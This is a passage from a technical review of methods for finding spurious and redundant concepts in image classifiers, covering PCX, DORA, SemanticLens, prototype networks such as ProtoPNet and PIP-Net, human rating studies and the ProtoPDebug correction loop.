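Dreyer and colleagues found two spurious concepts in the ImageNet class "carton". When they fitted a single prototype to the class, its most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole image. The second concept appeared in a cluster of training images far from the prototype, which show cats sitting in cartons. For these images, the network used the cat's features as evidence for "carton" and gave that label a high probability.

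A search for unusual predictions would find the cats but miss the watermark, because predictions based on the watermark are close to the prototype. A new photograph with the same watermark would probably not be flagged either. Spurious concepts aren't necessarily rare, so a reviewer has to inspect the typical prototypes as well as the outliers.

Whether a prediction counts as rare also depends on settings such as the number of prototypes. When the class had eight, the cats had their own prototype. The network and its predictions had not changed, but a cat in a carton would now be close to a prototype.

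Unusual predictions can also be sound. One low-likelihood example is a correctly labelled bald eagle hanging as an exhibit in a room. Concepts for the eagle's normal surroundings and its yellow beak contributed less than usual, but its feathers still counted. In the "tiger cat" class, so many training images show tigers that these mislabelled animals became typical. A real tiger cat asleep on a blanket was therefore an outlier, and the most similar of six prototypes represented tigers.

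Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether PCX detects images from unrelated datasets. For networks trained on the bird photographs, PCX had an average AUC of 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for a method that uses the softmax probability. In an example with an ImageNet network, PCX failed to flag a blurred photograph that the network had labelled "Windsor tie". Many training images of ties have low resolution, so blur was part of a typical strategy for the class.

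Dreyer and colleagues suggest examining the prototypes once and then checking new predictions against them automatically. This saves a lot of work, but the reviewer has to understand every important concept in the prototypes, which can be hard. For example, one unit that contributed to "carton" responds to thin lines, such as those in spider webs. Dreyer and colleagues think that either the lettering on the cartons or the watermark activates it. Lettering is arguably a fair clue to a carton, so the unit might be spurious only in images where it responds to the watermark.

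*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends PCX to networks that outline or locate objects. It clusters the relevance vectors of all training samples and labels each new prediction as ordinary or an outlier. Here too, the "ordinary" label can't rule out an artefact that is common in the training data.

### Searching for units unlike the rest

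In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) compare the units themselves. They expect a unit that detects watermarks to stand out in a layer where most units respond to fur, wheels or other parts of natural scenes.

The method needs no dataset. For each unit, it starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation, producing a synthetic image of what the unit responds to. This helps when the available photographs don't contain that concept. For example, one unit in CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate this unit most give a misleading impression of it.

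DORA then runs each unit's synthetic images through the network and records the average activation of every unit in the layer. If rᵢ is the resulting list for unit i, the distance between two units is

distance(i, j) = √((1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / 2)

The distance is 0 when the lists point the same way and about 0.71 when they are perpendicular. Suppose a layer has only units A and B. If A's images activate A at 10 and B at 8, and B's images activate A at 6 and B at 9, the lists are (10, 8) and (6, 9). Their cosine is 0.95 and their distance is 0.15. If each unit responds only to its own images, the lists are perpendicular and the distance is 0.71.

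These lists resemble activation profiles, but synthetic images might separate concepts that always occur together in photographs. An image generated for a woodpecker's head doesn't have to show a wing, so a head unit and a wing unit could be far apart even if every photograph shows both parts. Bykov and colleagues didn't test this.

To find outliers, DORA uses the Local Outlier Factor, which flags units that are much more isolated than their neighbours. Bykov and colleagues tested the approach on a network trained to recognise 200 classes of photographs and 10 handwritten digits, using only the distances to pick out the ten output units for digits. The version of the distance they later used on real networks had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.53 for a distance based on the correlation between activations over a dataset. Averaged over five ways of detecting outliers, however, the correlation-based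 distance did slightly better, at 0.80 against 0.76. White digits on black also differ from photographs much more obviously than a faint watermark does.

The results on ordinary networks are more persuasive. In ResNet-18, DORA flagged about 1% of the 512 units in the last layer before the class scores. The synthetic images for one of them, unit 154, contained patterns like Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues then added random Chinese characters to photographs and measured how well each unit distinguished them from unmarked ones. Unit 154 did best, with an AUC of 0.94. When they gave the network the synthetic images for this unit and its close neighbours, "carton" was among its most frequent predictions.

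PCX and DORA seem to have found the same problem, the watermark, but PCX found it in the most typical carton predictions and DORA found it in an unusual unit. These descriptions can both be correct because PCX compares predictions within a class, where the watermark is common, while DORA compares units within a layer, and the watermark is unlike most other things the network detects.

Many of the units that DORA flagged were not clearly watermark detectors. In MobileNetV2, it flagged 13 of 1,280 units, and the synthetic images for four of them resembled Chinese characters. In a version of CLIP, it flagged six of 2,048. One responded to white backgrounds, while the others seemed to detect rare but natural concepts. DORA can also miss relevant units. In DenseNet-121, a unit for Latin text appeared among the outliers only when Bykov and colleagues raised the share of flagged units from 1% to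 3.5%. They also point out that if an artefact affects many units, those units no longer look unusual.

DORA has no separate score for redundancy, but a small distance suggests that two units respond to similar things. The neighbours of unit 154 also detected the Chinese characters, so a reviewer who flags one unit should check those closest to it. But two close units may both be necessary. The output units for "broom" and "safe" in ResNet-18 represent different classes, so the network needs both. They were close because some of the photographs that most strongly activated both contained watermarks, which suggests a shared spurious concept.

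### Comparing units through a second model

SemanticLens uses a second model to judge what each unit represents. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the images that activate a unit most strongly, usually 30, and crop each to the part that matters for the unit. They pass the crops through CLIP, which turns each into a vector, and average the vectors:

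θ = (F(x₁) + F(x₂) + ... + F(xₙ)) / n

Here F(x) is CLIP's vector for crop x. Averaging reduces the influence of whatever else is in the crops. The similarity of two units is the cosine between their averages, so the units can come from different layers or even different networks.

The redundancy score for a set of units is the average of each unit's highest similarity to any other unit. Suppose units A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C have 0.3, and B and C have 0.2. The highest similarities are 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.3 for C, so the redundancy score is 0.7. The score doesn't show which units repeat each other, so a reviewer would still need the list of pairs.

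In user studies with more than 200 participants, SemanticLens's scores for similarity and two other properties of concepts each correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. SemanticLens therefore measures whether two concepts mean the same thing to a person more directly than a distance in the latent space does, although it inherits any errors CLIP makes.

Concepts that look alike to a person can still have different uses in the network. In Dreyer and colleagues' terms, semantic redundancy does not necessarily imply functional redundancy. They give the example of zebra stripes and the stripes of a striped boarfish. CLIP may place the units for the two kinds of stripes close together, but a network that has to tell the animals apart may need both.

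Some repetition may also be useful. Dreyer and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, made the units of one type of network more redundant. They explain that repeated concepts make predictions more robust when units are missing. A penalty on total activation reduced redundancy.

To find spurious concepts, the user writes a list of valid and spurious concepts for a class, and CLIP turns each description into a vector. Each unit gets two scores:

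valid alignment = highest similarity to a valid concept − similarity to an empty description

spurious alignment = highest similarity to a spurious concept − similarity to an empty description

For example, if a unit has a similarity of 0.31 to "palm tree", 0.22 to "curved horns" and 0.24 to the empty description, its spurious alignment for the class "ox" is 0.07 and its valid alignment is −0.02. SemanticLens combines these scores with concept relevance, because a palm tree unit matters for this class only if the network uses it to recognise oxen.

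Dreyer and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and found that it relied on units for palm trees, Indian people and carts when it recognised oxen. They then generated images that contained these concepts but no ox. When an image contained only one of them, the network's score for "ox" separated the generated images from real photographs of oxen with an AUC above 0.98. When all three appeared together, the AUC fell to 0.91 and "ox" was among the network's top five labels for more than half of the images, so testing each concept separately would have understated the problem.

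The list alone was not enough to find all of these concepts. In an earlier layer, the units for palm trees, Indian people and a watermark matched none of the descriptions Dreyer and colleagues had prepared, so they identified the concepts by looking at the images that activated the units. A reviewer can use SemanticLens to find important units that match nothing on the list, but someone still has to work out what those units respond to.

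Removing the units that a search finds can help only a little, as a medical example shows. Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, using a version of CLIP trained on images of skin. They labelled 40 of the 512 units in one layer as responding to artefacts, including rulers, plasters and reddish skin. Removing these units improved accuracy on images without artefacts, as did retraining the network on images with artefacts added at random. For melanoma, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. But removing the units made the network only slightly less sensitive to artefacts, and a red tint still lowered its accuracy on images without melanoma by over 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity. The remaining units probably still carried information about the artefacts. Deleting one prototype similarly failed to remove the yellow square from the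 road sign network.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) automates the judgement of whether a concept is spurious. It analyses CLIP using only the network's weights, which it breaks down into directions called singular vectors. Each vector has a singular value that sets how strongly it affects the network's internal features. The method describes each vector with five concepts, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, rates from 1 to 5 how closely the five relate to background or location. If the rating is 3 or more, the method treats the vector as spurious and sets its singular value to zero. Automating the ratings makes it possible to check 4,096 vectors, far more than a person could reasonably inspect.

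The procedure suits Waterbirds, the bird dataset it was tested on, because the task is to classify the bird regardless of its surroundings. The rating measures only whether a vector concerns the background, so the person who sets up the task has to decide that the background is spurious. The rule could also delete useful features of the birds, since a vector described by both plumage and water might get a rating of 3 and lose its effect entirely.

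## Why a similarity score cannot show that a concept is meaningful

Distances between vectors, activation profiles and overlapping regions all measure whether a network treats two things alike. A reviewer also needs to know whether people would see them as alike, and whether what they share is a good reason for the label. The answers to these three questions can differ:

| Two patches | Does the network treat them alike? | Do people see them as alike? | Do they give a good reason for the label? |
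|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads of one woodpecker species | yes | yes | yes |
| Two copies of a watermark | yes | yes | no |
| A sun and a dog, when either is enough for the label | possibly | no | yes |
| A bird's head and a stomach with slightly altered pixels | possibly | no | no |
| The same head with and without image compression | possibly not | yes | yes |

Nothing computed from the network and its images alone can show whether a property is a good reason for a classification. In the earlier example, every training photograph of the crested auklet contains a blue square. Suppose all these photographs come from one archive, which stamps a blue square on its pictures, and no other photograph in the collection comes from there. One team wants to recognise auklets, and another wants to recognise pictures from the archive. Both teams have the same photographs in the same two groups, so with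 the same settings they train the same network and get the same similarity scores. But the square is spurious for the auklet team and a good clue for the archive team, because they want the label to mean different things, and the data don't record the intended meaning.

Researchers can more easily find out whether people see two patches as alike, because they can ask. A similarity score might predict people's answers well.

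### Small changes that mislead the network

Chen and colleagues write that the patches nearest to a ProtoPNet prototype generally all show the same concept. For one prototype, the nearest patches are all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another they are all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. This suggests that the network's similarity scores agree with human judgment for the closest matches in ordinary photographs.

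Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations are interpretable only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They designed one experiment to look for patches that the network rates as similar but a person does not, and another to look for the reverse.

To show that the network can find unlike patches similar, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then altered the pixels to move the match somewhere absurd, such as the stomach. The alteration maximises

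average activation in the target cells − average activation in the original cells

The method computes how to change each pixel to increase this difference, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this 40 times. It alters only the relevant patches and changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range in total, or about 3%, which is too little for people to see.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs, each with a different convolutional network, and the attack worked on examples from all three. In one case, the head prototype matched the altered stomach more strongly than it had matched the real head. The network still classified all the altered photographs correctly, so the explanations could stop making sense without any drop in accuracy.

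These examples prove that a high activation doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance. The alterations were designed to mislead the network, so the examples don't show how often a high activation occurs without one in ordinary photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues don't find the result very surprising, since neural networks are known to be sensitive to such noise.

In their other experiment, they picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and applied heavy JPEG compression, at 20% quality, to the images of those species. This is closer to what could happen by accident, for example if someone collected the photographs from two sources. They trained three new ProtoPNets on this mixture, then took test photographs from the compressed species. For each photograph whose compressed version the network classified correctly, they compared the best-matching prototype's activation on that version with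 the activation on the uncompressed version.

The activation dropped sharply without the compression, although the two versions look almost the same to a person. The scores of different prototypes didn't all shrink by the same proportion, so compression can change which prototypes seem most important. Accuracy also fell, which supports the conclusion that the networks had learned to use traces of compression as evidence for a species.

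The explanation presents a bird's head next to a similar head from the training data but doesn't show that part of the match depends on image compression, so a reviewer would probably approve the prototype. Compression could also hide duplicate prototypes. If two species have the same wing bar but only one species' photographs are compressed, their wing-bar prototypes may look identical to a reviewer but activate on different images.

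Hoffmann and colleagues expect similar problems with other kinds of noise, such as the speckle in ultrasound images. They consider the flaw more serious for medical images than for birds, because people easily notice an absurd match between birds. Training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. They call for caution but don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

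### What people thought of the matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, about prototypes and matches in ordinary photographs. To qualify, annotators had to judge seven test comparisons without a mistake. Three people then judged each set of ten comparisons, two of which had known answers to catch careless work. Davoodi and colleagues don't state how many people took part in total.

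They tested six part-prototype methods: ProtoPNet, Deformable ProtoPNet, TesNet, ProtoPool, ProtoTree and SPARROW. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and SPARROW adds loss terms to ProtoPNet that are meant to make prototypes distinct and coherent. They also tested ACE, which finds concepts in an ordinary network by cutting images into segments and grouping the similar ones. The images came from the bird dataset, a dataset of cars, and seven ImageNet classes of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves.

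Annotators judged the prototypes by comparing two at a time, each from a different method, and choosing the better one, both or neither. They were asked to imagine someone pointing at the marked region and giving it as the reason this is, for example, a bird. They judged the matches by comparing two pairs of images, each showing a prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph. They chose the pair whose regions were more alike, both pairs or neither. ACE doesn't classify images, so its pair was two patches from the same concept.

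The next table gives the percentage of prototypes and matches that annotators accepted, from 1,304 comparisons of prototypes and 1,984 of matches.

| Method | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 40.41% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26% | 35.03% |
| SPARROW | 51.79% | 36.74% |
| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 34.97% |
| TesNet | 95.18% | 42.98% |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 31.71% |
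| ACE | 53.25% | 30.56% |

Annotators rejected more than half of the matches for every method. For the classifiers, Davoodi and colleagues had chosen the prototypes most important for classifying each photograph, so the networks relied on these matches. This is much stronger evidence than the altered stomachs that networks and people judge similarity differently, because nobody had tampered with the photographs.

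The wording of the task may have lowered the scores somewhat. Annotators could choose both pairs, but the instructions also asked for the more similar one, so some people may have picked only one when both were acceptable. The instructions for judging prototypes had the same ambiguity, but TesNet scored 95% on that task. The wording alone therefore probably doesn't explain why no method reached 50% for matches.

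A reviewer shouldn't judge a prototype from its source patch alone. A clear picture of a wing is weak evidence that the prototype will match wings in other photographs. People accepted nearly 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes but only 35% of their matches.

The table also gives little evidence that distinct vectors make meaningful prototypes. TesNet, Deformable ProtoPNet and SPARROW all have loss terms that increase the angles between prototypes, yet people accepted 95%, 60% and 52% of their prototypes, respectively. The methods differ in many other ways, so larger angles could still help, but they clearly aren't enough to make prototypes meaningful.

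In a third experiment, annotators saw the ten most active prototypes for a photograph and guessed which class the network had chosen. They were right 96.01% of the time for ProtoPNet and 92.86% for TesNet, but only 48.77% for ProtoPool, whose prototypes each belong to several classes. High accuracy was possible despite the poor ratings for matches because each prototype came with its activation and a class number. Annotators could add up the evidence for each class without judging whether the pictures looked alike. People can therefore use the network's arithmetic to predict its answer even when they don't recognise the concepts.

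### High accuracy with seven prototypes

While preparing the study, Davoodi and colleagues found that TesNet could reach about 88% accuracy with only one prototype for each of the seven ImageNet classes. The prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched. They don't give ratings for this case, but they explain that a classifier only needs an image to be closer to the prototype of its own class than to the others, so the image can be far from all of them.

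Suppose a photograph of a fox has a squared distance of 0.80 from the fox prototype and 1.20 from each of the other six. With ε at 0.0001, ProtoPNet's activation formula gives 0.81 for the fox prototype and 0.61 for each of the others, so the network correctly labels the photograph a fox. The match is still extremely weak compared with an exact copy of the prototype's source patch, which would have an activation of 9.21.

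Training a network to predict the correct label therefore doesn't require strong matches to its prototypes. It may even discourage them when there are few prototypes, because a single fox prototype has to match faces, tails and whole animals seen from a distance. Removing duplicate prototypes makes an explanation shorter, but if the network then trains further with too few prototypes, each may come to represent several different features.

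### One prototype for the sun and the dog

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues) illustrates this danger with clip-art scenes of two children. The children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A readable explanation would have one prototype for the sun and one for the dog. But ProtoPNet's training encourages images of the same class to match the same prototypes, so it could produce a single prototype for both.

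For example, the network might give every sun and every dog the feature vector (0.9, 0.1), and everything else (0.1, 0.1). A prototype at (0.9, 0.1) would then classify every picture perfectly. The distance between a sun's vector and a dog's would be zero, so no comparison based on these vectors could separate them. Yet suns and dogs look nothing alike, and they share only the label, which is that they make the children happy. Nauta and colleagues present this as something existing networks could learn, not as a measured result.

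One remedy is to train the prototypes before the network is given any labels. This method makes two copies of each training image and alters each copy differently, but only in ways that a person would still consider the copies similar. The network then learns to assign corresponding patches of the two copies to the same prototype.

At each location, PIP-Net's softmax gives a list of values that add up to 1, one per prototype. If z′ and z″ are the lists for the same location in the two copies, the alignment loss is

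alignment loss = −average of log(z′ · z″)

where the average runs over all locations. Suppose there are three prototypes and one copy has the list (0.9, 0.1, 0.0). If the other has (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the dot product is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the other has (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so that its patch mostly belongs to a different prototype, the dot product is 0.17 and the loss is 1.77. The loss is zero only if both copies assign the patch entirely to the same prototype.

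The network could achieve this by assigning every image patch to the same prototype, so another loss term penalises any prototype that doesn't appear in the current batch of images. After ten passes through the data, training also uses the labels and keeps both loss terms.

With this approach, training doesn't initially push the network to treat the sun and the dog alike, because nothing in the two altered copies connects them. Training with labels later does, but by then the network has learned to distinguish them, and the alignment loss still favours consistent prototypes.

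### Evidence that altered copies help

Nauta and colleagues tested the result by measuring purity. For each prototype, they took the ten highest-scoring bird patches and checked how many contained the same annotated part, such as an eye. A purity of 1 means that all ten contain that part.

| Network | Prototypes | Purity on test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 0.43 |
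| ProtoPool | 202 | 0.36 |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 0.14 |
| PIP-Net with ResNet-50 | 731 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net with ConvNeXt | 495 | 0.93 |

Among the older methods, purity falls as the number of prototypes falls, which fits the sun-and-dog argument. This is weak evidence because there are only four methods, and the gap between ProtoPNet and ProtoPShare is small compared with the variation among prototypes. ProtoTree's low score agrees better with the Mechanical Turk ratings, in which people liked its prototypes but rejected most of their matches.

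PIP-Net has the purest prototypes, but altered copies don't explain all of the improvement. The older methods in the table use ResNet, and PIP-Net's purity with ResNet is 0.65. Switching to ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, raises it to 0.93. After the label-free stage alone, purity was 0.29 with ResNet, lower than ProtoPNet's, and 0.60 with ConvNeXt. Training with labels therefore raised purity, even though, according to the sun-and-dog argument, labels cause mixed prototypes. One possible reason is that training removed many impure prototypes from the final average, which includes only those with a nonzero weight for some class.

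Purity is also computed without asking people to rate the prototypes. Two patches that both contain a wing can look quite different, and a prototype for "anything bright blue" would score badly even though people would understand it at once, a point Nauta and colleagues also make. The score covers only the ten best patches for each prototype. Over the whole test set, Schlinge and colleagues found PIP-Net only slightly more consistent than older networks.

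Nauta and colleagues ran a broader test on PartImageNet, a set of 158 ImageNet classes with outlines of object parts. They counted every patch where a prototype scored above 0.5, and purity averaged 92%. High purity is therefore less likely to be limited to a few hand-picked patches, but this result again comes from ConvNeXt, and they didn't run the older methods on this dataset.

What the network learns also depends on the choice of alterations. If the designer thinks to include compression, the network should learn to ignore it, which might prevent the failure that Hoffmann and colleagues found. If the alterations change colours, the network may learn to treat differently coloured patches alike, even when colour separates two species. Watermarks remain recognisable after the alterations, so this kind of training could also produce a very pure watermark prototype.

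A second model, such as the CLIP model used by SemanticLens or a model trained on people's ratings, can also bring a score closer to human judgement, but it can introduce its own errors. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hide and Seek* that models trained to match images with text may give similar vectors to "baldness" and "male" because of their biases.

### Spurious signals that nobody suspects

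Even if people and the network agreed on which patches are alike, a reviewer would still have to notice when the shared property is spurious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people notice spurious properties when they don't know what to look for. The explanations came from methods for ordinary networks, not part-prototype networks.

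They planted one of three signals (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the signal, and normal if fewer than 10% switched to any given class, whichever of the three signals was added.

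Four of the methods produce maps of the pixels that matter. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

| Maps compared | Three of the methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
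| Spurious and normal networks, both on tagged images | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the image contains it and the network uses it. In the second row, the normal network's maps look fairly similar even though it doesn't rely on the tag, so someone who saw the tag highlighted could wrongly conclude that the network depended on it.

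The third row represents a user who has only untagged images. A high similarity would mean that the spurious network's maps look normal and show no sign of the problem. Guided Backprop's similarity is high, but the other methods score around 0.37, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb, so their maps did change. The change may still be of little use in practice, since the user usually has only one network and nothing to compare it with.

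For the blurred background, the maps were poor even on images with the signal. Their similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.21 for the hand X-rays.

TCAV, another of the tested methods, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them. When the user tested only ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, the results for the spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly, so the user has to suspect the tag before TCAV can detect it.

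Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Not told, normal network | Not told, spurious network | Told, normal network | Told, spurious network |
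|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Pixel maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the spurious network only when they knew about the possible signals and had TCAV scores. Without a warning, people who saw pixel maps or TCAV scores still rated the spurious network one point below the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated them equally. But their median rating for the spurious network was 3, the middle of the scale, so a typical user who saw an explanation was unsure about it.

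A method that finds concepts without being told what to look for might avoid this problem, but only if it can isolate the spurious concept. ACE, for example, cuts images into segments and tests the groups it finds. When Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms on images with the planted tag, the tag became a separate segment in only 25% of the examples. They found segmentation ineffective for the stripes and the blur. If the tag never gets its own segment, ACE has no tag concept to compare or show to a reviewer.

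However, the 25% is a rate per image, not the chance of discovering the tag in a whole dataset. If 1,000 training images contain the tag, ACE might isolate it in 250 of them, which could be enough to form a group.

Part-prototype networks don't depend on segmentation, and they show actual patches, so a reviewer might notice a hospital tag without suspecting it beforehand. A tag on the edge of a patch that mainly shows bone would be easier to overlook. Blur or compression may leave no visible clue in the patch, as in the compressed bird photographs. A reviewer who does notice something odd still has to decide whether it is spurious, which Adebayo and colleagues write ultimately requires expertise in the subject.

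### When the reference labels are wrong

Scores that compare prototypes with labelled parts or concepts have another weakness, because faulty labels may cause a low score. Tokas and colleagues found this when testing their method for measuring how much a concept affects a prediction. They used Broden, a collection of example images for 170 concepts, to check which concepts their image encoder, SigLIP, could recognise.

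SigLIP turns both images and text into vectors. Tokas and colleagues turned each concept's name into a vector and scored images by how far their vectors pointed in that direction. They then checked whether the scores separated images labelled as showing the concept from those labelled as not showing it. If the scores didn't, SigLIP apparently couldn't recognise the concept.

Tokas and colleagues inspected the concepts with the worst results, including "beak", "clock", "eye" and "faucet", and found that the labels were wrong. They dropped 27 concepts and kept the other 143.

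A small calculation shows how bad labels can make a good encoder look poor. Suppose that only 20% of the images labelled "beak" show a beak, that none of the other images do, and that the encoder gives every real beak a high score and everything else the same low score. Its AUC, the chance that a random image labelled "beak" outscores a random image without the label, counting ties as half, is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

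This is close to guessing, so an encoder that never makes a mistake seems barely able to recognise beaks.

Tokas and colleagues report inspecting only the worst concepts, so the remaining 143 may also contain errors. An encoder can still predict labels that are consistently wrong. For example, if most images labelled "beak" showed whole birds and the others showed no birds, an encoder that recognised birds would get a high score without recognising beaks. Dropping only low-scoring concepts also makes the encoder look better, even if the encoder caused some of the low scores.

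The same caution applies to purity, Coverage and consistency, because they all depend on part annotations. Before concluding that a prototype mixes several concepts, a reviewer should look at the patches and check that the annotations are right.

### Using scores to rank pairs

A similarity score is still useful for deciding which pairs of prototypes to inspect first. Nobody can inspect all 1,999,000 pairs of 2,000 prototypes, but a reviewer can inspect the 500 most similar. The reviewer's decisions on these pairs also make it possible to measure how well the score works, by counting false alarms (flagged pairs that the reviewer doesn't consider repeats) and misses (unflagged repeats).

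Suppose the reviewer confirms 350 of the 500 flagged pairs. The other 150 (30%) are false alarms, perhaps including heads and wings that always appear together. To estimate how many repeats the score missed, the reviewer also has to inspect some unflagged pairs. If a random sample of 2,000 contains two repeats, the rate is 0.1%. At that rate, the 1,998,500 unflagged pairs would include about 2,000 repeats, so the score may have found only about 15% of the total.

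That estimate is very rough because it depends on only two pairs. The plausible range is about 240 to 7,200 missed repeats, so the score could have found anywhere from 5% to 59% of all repeats. If the score ranks pairs at all well, most of the missed repeats should lie just below the cut-off, and sampling more pairs there would narrow the range. Sampling pairs within a class separately from pairs in different classes would also help, since distance misses more repeats between classes.

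These rates measure agreement with the reviewer, so they are only as reliable as the reviewer's judgement. A reviewer who sees only source patches might wrongly confirm a green prototype and a speckled one as repeats, and the score would be counted as correct. Showing the reviewer several matches for each prototype should help, because the colour and the texture will sometimes appear separately.

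For spurious prototypes, false alarms are just as easy to count, but misses are harder because the reviewer may overlook the same artefact that the score failed to flag. Researchers can plant a known artefact in the training images and reliably count how often a search finds it. That result applies only to similar artefacts, so a search that finds every hospital tag may still miss a blurred background.

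## How people review prototypes and correct the network

Reviewers judge a prototype from the evidence they are shown, so poor evidence can lead to a wrong judgment. Their judgment has no effect until someone corrects the network to match it, and that correction can also go wrong.

### What a reviewer needs to see

People in the study by Davoodi and colleagues often approved a prototype and then rejected its matches, so a reviewer needs to see both the prototype's source patch and the images that activate the prototype most.

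Seeing several patches side by side helps people narrow down what a prototype could represent. If ten patches are all speckled but vary in colour, the prototype probably responds to the speckles. PIP-Net shows ten patches for each prototype. ProtoConcepts, by Ma and colleagues, also uses several patches to make the underlying concept easier to recognise, according to *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025).

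More patches don't help when two properties, such as shape and colour, always appear together. In the yellow-square example by Bontempelli and colleagues, if every square in the data is yellow and nothing else is, ten patches will show ten yellow squares. The reviewer then needs images in which someone has changed one property and left the other alone. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, whose pelican prototype had the same ambiguity, proposed a method that alters images in this way and measures the effect on the activation. These made-up activations show how it could separate three prototypes:

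| Image | Prototype 1 | Prototype 2 | Prototype 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Blue square | 1.1 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Yellow circle | 4.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The first prototype responds to colour, the second to shape, and the third needs both.

An altered image can be unlike anything in the training data, which may also cause the activation to drop. Bontempelli and colleagues point out that the method diagnoses faults but does not fix them. LucidPPN separates colour from other features inside the network, so a reviewer can see how much colour matters without altering any images.

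A reviewer would need all this evidence for two prototypes at once to judge whether they are redundant. The three correction methods described below ask people about one prototype at a time, so none of them collects judgments about redundancy.

### From a verdict to a correction

Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that a reviewer choose a correction by first checking whether the network already has enough good concepts to reach the correct label. If it has sound prototypes for a woodpecker's head and wing as well as one for a watermark, correcting the weights is enough. If a species has only two prototypes and both show the watermark, no choice of weights will help, and the network has to learn different concepts.

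When a reviewer has judged a prototype spurious, penalising the network for using the prototype with that number fails to correct the problem. Prototypes change during training, so the one with that number may soon represent something harmless but still be penalised. The network can also learn the same spurious concept again under another number.

Bontempelli and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a class that has two prototypes. Half of its training images contain a green circle, the other half contain a pink triangle, and all of them contain a yellow square. If the network is barred from using the square as prototype 1, it can still use it as prototype 2 and classify every training image correctly. The penalty therefore has to apply to the concept, whichever prototype represents it.

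### The ProtoPDebug loop

ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli and colleagues introduced with the crested auklet example, does this by storing examples of the concepts that a reviewer rejects. It works in rounds:

1. It shows the reviewer each prototype's activation maps on the training images that activate it most (five or ten in the experiments).
2. The reviewer marks matches that look spurious and, optionally, matches that look especially good.
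3. ProtoPDebug cuts out the box that contains 95% of the activation and passes it through the network to get its features. It adds them to a forbidden set or a valid set. The reviewer can forbid a concept for one class or for all of them.
4. It trains the network further with two extra loss terms, then starts another round. The process ends when the reviewer finds no more spurious matches.

The size of the box matters because the reviewer's verdict applies to everything inside it. Taken literally, the 95% rule could produce a very large box. In the earlier example of a 7 by 7 map with one activation of 4.61 and 48 of 1.10, only a box around the whole photograph contains 95% of the total activation. Bontempelli and colleagues may mean ProtoPNet's usual box around the top 5% of values, which is much smaller.

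The two extra terms use ProtoPNet's activation function, written here as act:

forgetting loss = (1/n) Σ max act(p, f)

remembering loss = −(1/n) Σ min act(p, u)

The sums run over the n classes. For each class, the maximum covers every pair of one of its prototypes p and one of its forbidden cut-outs f, and the minimum covers every pair of a prototype p and a valid cut-out u. Training minimises

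ProtoPNet's loss + λ₁ × forgetting loss + λ₂ × remembering loss

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms.

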